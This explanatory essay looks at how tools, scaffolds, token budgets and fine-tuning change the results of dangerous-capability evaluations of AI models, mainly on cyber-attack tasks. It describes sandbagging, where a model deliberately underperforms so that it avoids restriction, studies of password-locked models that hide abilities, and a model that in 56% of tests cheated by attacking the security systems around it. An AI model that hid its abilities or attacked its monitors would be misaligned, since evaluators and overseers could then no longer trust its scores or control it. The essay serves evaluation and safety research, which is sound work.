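# Should dangerous-capability evaluations restore removed tools and scaffolding before a model is judged safe?

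## What is tested, and what can be missing from the test?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. Developers and regulators set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that scores below the threshold can be released with lighter safeguards.

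A language model is usually used with other resources, such as a web browser, a command line, a program that keeps it going from one step to the next, and a set amount of computation. A model that fails the test may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have tested it without something that an attacker, a customer or the developer could supply later. Evaluators must therefore decide whether to restore the missing parts before anyone calls the model safe.

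### From threat to threshold

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the general form of the test. Evaluators measure a model on proxy tasks, which are harmless or simplified stand-ins for the dangerous activity, and use the results to judge how close the model has come to a threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a cyber example to show the steps between the proxy tasks and that judgment.

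The example begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what route and against what target. In this one, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to start with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The choice of attacker also matters. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state has most of the rungs and a novice has few, so the same model can pose quite different risks depending on which of them uses it.

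Evaluators can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so they need proxy tasks. In cybersecurity these are usually capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to reach a random string, the flag. A computer can check the answer. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of challenges. One tests whether the model can discover flaws by identifying the file that contains a vulnerability and the vulnerable code in it, and the other tests whether the model can exploit flaws.

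The score means little without knowing how people do on the same tasks. Evaluators would estimate, ideally by experiment, how a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice perform with only internet search. If the model lifts the non-expert to the apprentice's level, it has crossed the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says evaluators must define the threshold while they design the test, not debate it afterwards. This strictness is justified because a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to pick tasks that its model does badly on.

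Company thresholds are broader than this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it automates whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets. At the "Critical" level, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. These thresholds can't be graded automatically, so OpenAI attaches indicative scores to its automated tests and leaves the verdict to an internal committee and the company's leadership. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework, though the company still applied these thresholds in September.

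### What surrounds the model

Suppose the evaluators give the model a single CTF challenge and nothing but the instructions. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it can explain how to scan a server for weaknesses, but to run the scan it needs a **tool**, something it can call while it works. With a command line, for example, the model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output as text.

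A model rarely finds a flag with one command. The **scaffold** is the software that turns the model into an agent by repeating this exchange. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, describes it as a program that lets the model repeatedly choose between using a tool and taking a step of reasoning. METR's simplest version had a short opening prompt and two tools, for running Bash and Python code. Scaffolds also manage memory, because a long intrusion produces more text than a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold used at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that replaces earlier turns with a summary when the record grows too long. A poor summary can leave out details such as a password the model found fifty steps earlier.

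The **inference budget** is the amount of computation the model may use, which evaluators usually count in tokens (fragments of words), turns or attempts. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on an Anthropic model from 2026, the limit was 2.5 million tokens a run on the easier CTFs, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on a simulated attack on a company network. An attempt that runs out of budget counts as a failure, even if the model was one command away from the flag. Evaluators also decide how often the model may submit an answer and whether it learns that an answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in each run of their main experiment, and in one of its two conditions they told the model whether each submission was correct. An intruder often gets similar feedback, for example by trying a stolen password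 and seeing whether it works.

Developers train their released models to refuse harmful requests, and a challenge that the model refuses scores zero, just like one it cannot solve. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a **helpful-only model**, a version that the developer trains to follow instructions without refusing.

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two uses of it in testing: removing safety filters and adding ability from specialist material. On the CTF challenge, fine-tuning to remove the filters would get the model to attempt the break-in, and fine-tuning on worked solutions to similar challenges might improve its attempt.

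All of this work to bring out the most a model can do is called **elicitation**. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sorts common practice into two methods. Developers can prompt and scaffold a helpful-only model, which is convenient because they can use the same model for many tests, or they can fine-tune for the particular dangerous task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score evaluators measured and the score further elicitation could reach, and it can be large.

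### Three reasons why something is missing

Sometimes the developer removed the component on purpose, by switching off browsing, training the model to refuse, or filtering material on dangerous subjects out of the training data. Cyber evaluators already routinely undo some of these removals. Anthropic says it is standard for cybersecurity evaluations to run models without the cyber safeguards included in its released products. The exploit scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on the first model the company placed at the Critical cyber level, come from a special access programme for defensive security work, and ordinary users get a more restricted configuration. Filtered data is harder to restore because it can't simply be switched back on.

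In other cases the component exists, but the evaluators left it out to save money or keep the comparison fair. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for attack and defence, gave every model the same simple scaffold and capped the cost of each run. McFadyen and colleagues also held the scaffold constant, so that differences in score would reflect the models more than the software around them. They deliberately kept their methods simple and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. These methods are sensible for ranking models, but the rankings don't establish what an attacker cannot do, because an attacker has no reason to use the same simple scaffold and may have far more to spend.

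Third, the component may not exist yet. A model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can stay the same for a year while programmers build better agents around them. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks for a score that reflects the ability the model could plausibly reach if people enhanced it after training. Because evaluators can't test a scaffold that hasn't been built, they can only estimate what it might add and leave a safety margin, a required distance between the measured score and the threshold.

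These cases differ in who could supply the missing part, and when. The developer can turn on browsing within a day, and a thief who has the weights can connect a browser within hours. A larger token budget takes only money, while better agent software takes time and someone else's work. People disagree about which of these a test should anticipate, and the answer depends a good deal on which actors the threat model covers.

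### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model succeeds at a test task, such as capturing a flag, it shows that it has the ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe this as a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure gives no upper bound, because more fine-tuning, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might turn it into a success. Few people in the field dispute this, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows an older distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it. It defines a system as having a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", but a test shows only what the system did.

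A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its underlying ability. METR's list of such failures includes refusals, a bug that cuts off the task instructions, broken tools, an incorrect time limit, and a model that gives up with most of its budget unused.

How much an evaluator learns when a model fails a test depends on how likely the test is to reveal an ability the model has. Suppose the evaluator thinks beforehand that the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. Suppose too that a model without the ability never passes, while a model with it passes with probability *p*. A pass then proves that the model has the ability. After a failure, the probability that the model has it is (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). With a thorough test, where *p* is 0.9, this is about 9%. With a poor one, where *p* is 0.1, it is about 47%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing. Elicitation is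 the attempt to raise *p*. But evaluators cannot determine *p* from the results, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has brought out a model's best performance.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks. The first, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network. The model completed all of them in 3 of its 10 attempts, so it had the ability, but an evaluator who ran only one attempt would probably have recorded a failure. The model never finished the second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. McFadyen and colleagues later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview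 had solved both simulations. The newer version may have been more capable, so its success does not show that the earlier one could have done the same with more help.

A success can also overstate a model's ability if the model saw the solution in its training data. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, but OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen the solutions, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A success also shows only what a model can do under the conditions of the test. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

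The verdict "not dangerous" requires more assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists three that a developer would need to defend, which are that the evaluators considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. A proxy task is valid only if success at it is *necessary* for success at the real attack. If an attack can succeed without any of the skills in the CTF challenges, failing every challenge doesn't show that the model is safe. In August 2026, after early results for Astra, OpenAI said that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber ability. It did not report that the model had reached that level until September 1, after further tests.

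### Can it, will it, and does anything stop it?

Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody steers it towards harm. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a user or the model itself from causing harm. Goemans and colleagues match each to a different argument for safety. The inability argument is that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The trustworthiness argument is that it could do the harmful thing but consistently will not. The control argument is that existing safeguards prevent it from doing so.

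OpenAI reported separate evidence on Astra's capability, propensity, and safeguards. To test capability, experts had the model attack a hardened browser, and it built a working chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer. To test propensity, OpenAI set very hard tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. In the safeguards test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into disallowed cyber work. None of these results can substitute for another. As CSIS points out, a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what a malicious user tells it to, and a disobedient model may be capable of very little.

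A single test score can nevertheless mix ability, propensity and safeguards. If evaluators leave refusals switched on, a safeguard lowers the score. If the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, its propensity lowers the score. A missing browser is harder to classify. It looks like a limit on ability, but OpenAI's framework counts restricted permissions and missing output channels among the safeguards against a model that acts on its own. So when a model fails an attack task because its browser is off, the developer has evidence for a control argument, but would also have to show that the browser will stay off.

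## How much do tools, scaffolding and computing budget change the result?

Researchers test how much a model's tools, scaffolding and computing budget matter by keeping its weights fixed, changing one of these and running the same tasks again. In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues varied the computing budget, with limits of between 5 million and 100 million tokens a run, across up to 12 models and seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

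### Raising the token budget

In the main experiment, six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five benchmarks from outside cybersecurity: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields) and HealthBench (answers in medical conversations). Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on its answers. McFadyen and colleagues added data that AISI had collected earlier, in much the same way, from ten models on 71 CTF challenges and five models on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

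To measure the effect of a larger budget, the team compared it with what other evaluators usually allow. It reviewed 61 published sources and found no token limit in 42. Some benchmarks limit minutes or turns instead, so the team counted how many tokens its own runs used before that limit would have stopped them. The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical budget and the tested one. Where typical budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest.

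| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

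The last column, calculated from the other three, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, which puts small and large increases on the same scale. In the study's figures, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both gained very little, but the budget rose by only 37% on TerminalBench and nearly doubled on SWE-Bench Pro. At TerminalBench's rate of gain, a tenfold budget increase would add about nine points, though this estimate is rough because it rests on such a small increase.

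AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This figure differs from the table because AISI measured the gain from 1 million tokens, well below the upper end of the typical range. Software tasks need large budgets, and evaluators who set higher token limits already provide most of the tokens that are useful.

The gains varied widely between models. On FrontierMath the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of 11.0, and the study used only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than eight points. The null result on HealthBench is much firmer. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing.

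The table leaves out the two cyber benchmarks, but AISI had published figures on cyber tasks in March 2026. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain required twice as many extra tokens as the last. An attacker could still afford this, since a run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

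A larger budget helped much less with defensive work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of a set of CTF challenges with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. For the defensive task, the model investigated records of past attacks on a company, as a security analyst would. Raising the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score on that task from 73.0% to only 73.9%, although it made several hundred more tool calls.

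### Where the curves level off, and why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as level if, at the pace of the last doubling of the budget, a tenfold larger budget would add less than one percentage point. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million, so their scores are lower bounds even for this one scaffold. But a curve counts as rising even if the last doubling added only 0.3 points, so a model that was still improving might not gain much from a somewhat larger budget.

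On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off because it seems to have reached the limit of its ability early on, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack. The earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was still improving at 100 million tokens.

Newer models usually got more out of a large budget. To explain this, McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts: which tasks a model can solve at all, how often it solves them, and how many tokens it needs. They counted a task as solvable if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and the additional CTF tasks were mostly hard. They were also more reliable on five of the six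 benchmarks and used fewer tokens on four. AISI's March report suggests that older models benefited less from extra tokens because they lost track of their progress on long tasks and recovered badly from mistakes, so they mostly used the tokens without getting further.

AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best current models, AISI estimates a rise from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps using the same small budget will therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

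The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it exceeds the length of the longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, which takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. A bigger budget can barely raise the score of a model that does this, so the lack of a gain reflects the limits of the tasks more than those of the model. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the set.

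### Starting again after a failure

An attacker with spare computing power could also run the agent several times, or use the time between runs to improve it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University, tested what a modest budget could do without any help from outside experts or stronger models. They tried five changes to an agent:

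- running it repeatedly from the beginning until one run succeeds
- allowing more rounds of action within each run
- having the model rewrite the task instructions after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools

Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The main test was 36 CTF challenges from a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues measured success with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. One could estimate this by making *k* attempts and seeing what happens, but the answer would depend heavily on luck. They instead made a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and calculated

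pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. Suppose an agent solves a challenge in 3 of 12 attempts. Its pass@1 is 25%. There are 792 ways to choose 5 attempts from the 12, and 126 of them contain no success, so its pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. The final score is the average over all challenges.

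The unmodified agent had a pass@1 of 0.58. With eight hours on one H100, a chip for running large AI models, Wei and colleagues raised the score by more than 40%, to above 0.81, for less than $36. Much of this gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. That comparison is fair for an attacker who needs one success and will recognise it, but it doesn't show that the agent became more skilful on each try. Some of the improvement was real, because rewriting the instructions worked better than repeating the same number of attempts, and it added only one step to each attempt.

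The other changes also had limits. More rounds helped up to a point, but the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs improved performance on new challenges after five passes through the examples. After ten passes, the model's attempts became more alike, so making many attempts helped less. The redesigned workflows beat the original, though results varied a good deal between designs.

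All of this assumes that the attacker can start each attempt afresh. Someone trying to crack a stolen, encrypted file can do so by working on a new copy each time. But a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a company may block an address that sends suspicious requests. Wei and colleagues call such targets stateful, because earlier actions change how the target responds later. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes twenty attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the target locks the attacker out after three attempts, that chance falls to 14%, and a defender who has noticed the failures may lower it further. Wei and colleagues therefore allowed only a single attempt against stateful targets and looked for gains in pass@1. An attacker can still prepare on a copy of the target, but collecting practice material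 and testing changes uses up a small budget quickly.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of tokens is better used on one long run or ten short ones. Ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. They added less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a tenth of the budget often isn't enough to make progress. Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

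HealthBench scores didn't improve with longer runs but improved a great deal with repeated ones, so a flat curve for one kind of extra computation doesn't rule out gains from another. But this scoring counts only the best of a model's ten answers. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs without feedback by the first or last answer, scores on most benchmarks fell. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. In a capture-the-flag task, finding the flag shows that an attempt succeeded, but a user who can't tell good medical advice from bad would not get the full gain.

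### Replacing the scaffold

In 2024 METR gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 tasks in programming, research, reasoning and a little cybersecurity. With a basic scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of them. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which it had trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant, solved 30% with essentially the same scaffold. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

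METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add a lot of ability to a model whose developer has already trained it well for this sort of work. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training. But it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried, so its results may understate how much ability further work could add. The tasks also did not test dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of the simple ReAct design, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a poor scaffold can evidently lower a model's performance by more than a sophisticated one raises it.

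A survey from the same period, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), suggested larger effects. It compared many kinds of improvement, such as adding a web browser, on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is an estimate of how many times as much training computation a model would need to get the same score without the improvement.

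Most of the improvements surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser gave a gain of more than 13 on one set of questions and cost about 0.01% as much as the original training. An elaborate scaffold that searched through possible solutions had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but running it took about 80 times as much computation.

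A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model equivalent to one with 20 times the training, because an improvement may help with only some tasks, as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers, ran no experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers also can't simply multiply the gains together. Eli and Joel, two researchers who tried to extend the analysis for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, decided that the data were too limited to forecast from. They called for experiments on how improvements combine and on tests of dangerous capabilities.

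METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that two commercial coding agents did not reliably beat METR's own scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have far longer instructions than those scaffolds, and each company tuned its agent for its own models. METR compared Claude Code with a simple loop, using Claude Opus 4.5, and compared Codex with a more complex METR scaffold, using GPT-5. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

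These products may have been at a disadvantage because companies design them for people who check on the work. Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also thought that better instructions to keep working might have helped both products moderately.

Other comparisons had similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. The simplest had only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the others had special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Differences between scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, so their success rates typically differed by a few percentage points at most. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of programming requests. In twelve comparisons with the simple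 scaffold, more elaborate scaffolds never clearly improved performance, and they clearly reduced it in five.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold shifted the same model's score by between 0 and 8 points. Changing the model can matter much more. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of coding benchmarks, cites research in which changing the model inside a fixed scaffold doubled or tripled the share of problems solved. One likely explanation for the weak effect of scaffolds is that a model with a command line can already search and edit files. Special tools make these jobs easier but don't let the model do much that it couldn't do before.

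Scaffolds differ far more in token use. Vats and Golev found that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. A wasteful scaffold does little harm to the score when the token budget is generous. With a tight budget, it will run out of tokens before finishing the task, and the model will score lower than it would with a more efficient scaffold.

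### When the scaffold discards the model's memory

The largest recent effect comes from outside the dangerous domains, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with humans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

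OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later made the comparison itself. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold, which preserves only the notes that the model writes down, and 99.9% on a second scaffold, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long records.

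These are the best scores from each scaffold, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting on both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the choice of setting explains very little of the gap. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second scaffold. The better results also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000 for the highest setting.

ARC Prize still reports both figures, since the standard scaffold treats every company's model alike. That scaffold would be a poor choice for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker would let the agent keep its reasoning. Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also distort accounts of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including the site's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which the older model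 had earned on the standard scaffold.

Memory also explains the large gain in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), which restricted a coding agent to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time. One version of the scaffold showed the model the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the space filled up and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. With the second version, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same settings helped three other models without adjustment. The limit was far tighter than those in AISI's study, where every model could take in at least 200,000 tokens, so a normal coding agent would probably gain less.

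### What predicts a large gain

Most of these results make sense if an addition helps only when the model was failing for lack of it. A coding agent that already has a command line and enough memory gains little from a more polished scaffold, but an agent that forgets its plans after every move gains much more from being able to remember them. No amount of computation helps a model that won't attempt the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the CTF challenges before making any tool calls, so its score would have been zero at any budget.

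The length of a task is a useful guide to the token budget it needs. AISI compared the time skilled humans need for 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

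The result also depends on whether the model can check its own work. An agent that writes an exploit can run it, see that it fails and try something else, so additional tokens give it more chances to correct mistakes. AISI suspects that gains are smaller where feedback is slow, unclear or missing. This would fit the HealthBench results and is a reason for caution about applying cyber results to biological weapons, where a failed laboratory step may take days to detect. None of these experiments measured a biological threat directly.

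Null results can also go out of date. METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving before they reached 500,000 tokens, so in 2024 a larger budget looked like a waste of money. According to AISI and Irregular, this changed for cyber tasks with models released from November 2025 onwards, which made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed.

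## Can fine-tuning reveal abilities that a model refuses or hides?

Evaluators can see a refusal in the record of a run, but other kinds of underperformance look like ordinary mistakes. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, a lot of it mediocre, so it may imitate weaker work than it could produce. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, for example because it has worked out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

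A better prompt sometimes overcomes these problems, but evaluators can't try every prompt. They can instead change the model's weights by fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of the task done well, called demonstrations, and train the model to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

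Supervised fine-tuning needs someone who can do the task. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise success, so it suits CTF challenges, where a computer can check the flag. But the model must sometimes succeed during training, or there will be no successes to reinforce.

A low score after fine-tuning is still ambiguous, so to test the method itself, evaluators need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

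### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built such models. They say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of problems, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get the model to exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability is hidden from evaluators who don't know which prompt brings it out.

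In a password-locked model, that prompt is one that contains the password. The team took models with about 7 billion weights and trained them to give two different answers to each practice problem *x*:

- *x* alone → an answer from a much weaker model
- password + *x* + password → a good answer

The score with the password shows what the model can do. The team fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and measured how much of that score it regained. The table shows the results of fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations.

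| Task | Problems | Source of demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Nearly full, from a few examples |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Nearly full, from a few examples |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Fast at first, then well short of full |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Correct answers | Nearly full, from a few hundred examples |

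A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the tasks that require a long answer, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions needed more examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution.

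Fine-tuning also unlocked abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics restored the others, while training on mathematics helped restore coding ability and vice versa. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, though separate passwords produced weaker locks. Results for multiple-choice questions varied by subject.

Recovery fell short under several conditions. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, left the locked model better than Llama-7B but well below its real ability, however many the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think this weakens the conclusions from those tests. The code explanations also fell short, probably because the model couldn't imitate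 the reference explanations well, even though they were good. Answers from the strong model that the locked model had originally imitated gave nearly full recovery on every task, but an evaluator facing a real hidden ability wouldn't have those answers. Demonstrations from a subject area that had played no part in the locking weren't very effective either.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, using no demonstrations and only feedback on whether each answer was correct. In one method, the locked model answered 640 problems and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, repeating the cycle 50 times for a total of 32,000 answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so rarely found a correct solution to reinforce.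 When the team locked a model into producing random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Adding some demonstrations of middling quality often gave good results in fewer steps.

The team had added its locks by fine-tuning, which might have made them easy to remove with more fine-tuning. To check, the team trained tiny models from scratch with the lock already in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations.

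Greenblatt and colleagues say little about how fine-tuning compares with better prompts, because they did not specifically try to make their models resist prompting. In a later experiment, *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered hidden coding ability.

A password is also a much simpler mechanism than whatever might hide an ability in a real model. The team had trained the strong behaviour directly, which probably made it easier to bring back. The locked models' poor answers were still attempts to imitate good ones, so reinforcement learning had attempts it could reward. It would have fewer in a model that never comes near the dangerous behaviour.

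### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker can remove those refusals, so its refusal rate is weak evidence that it is safe. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could.

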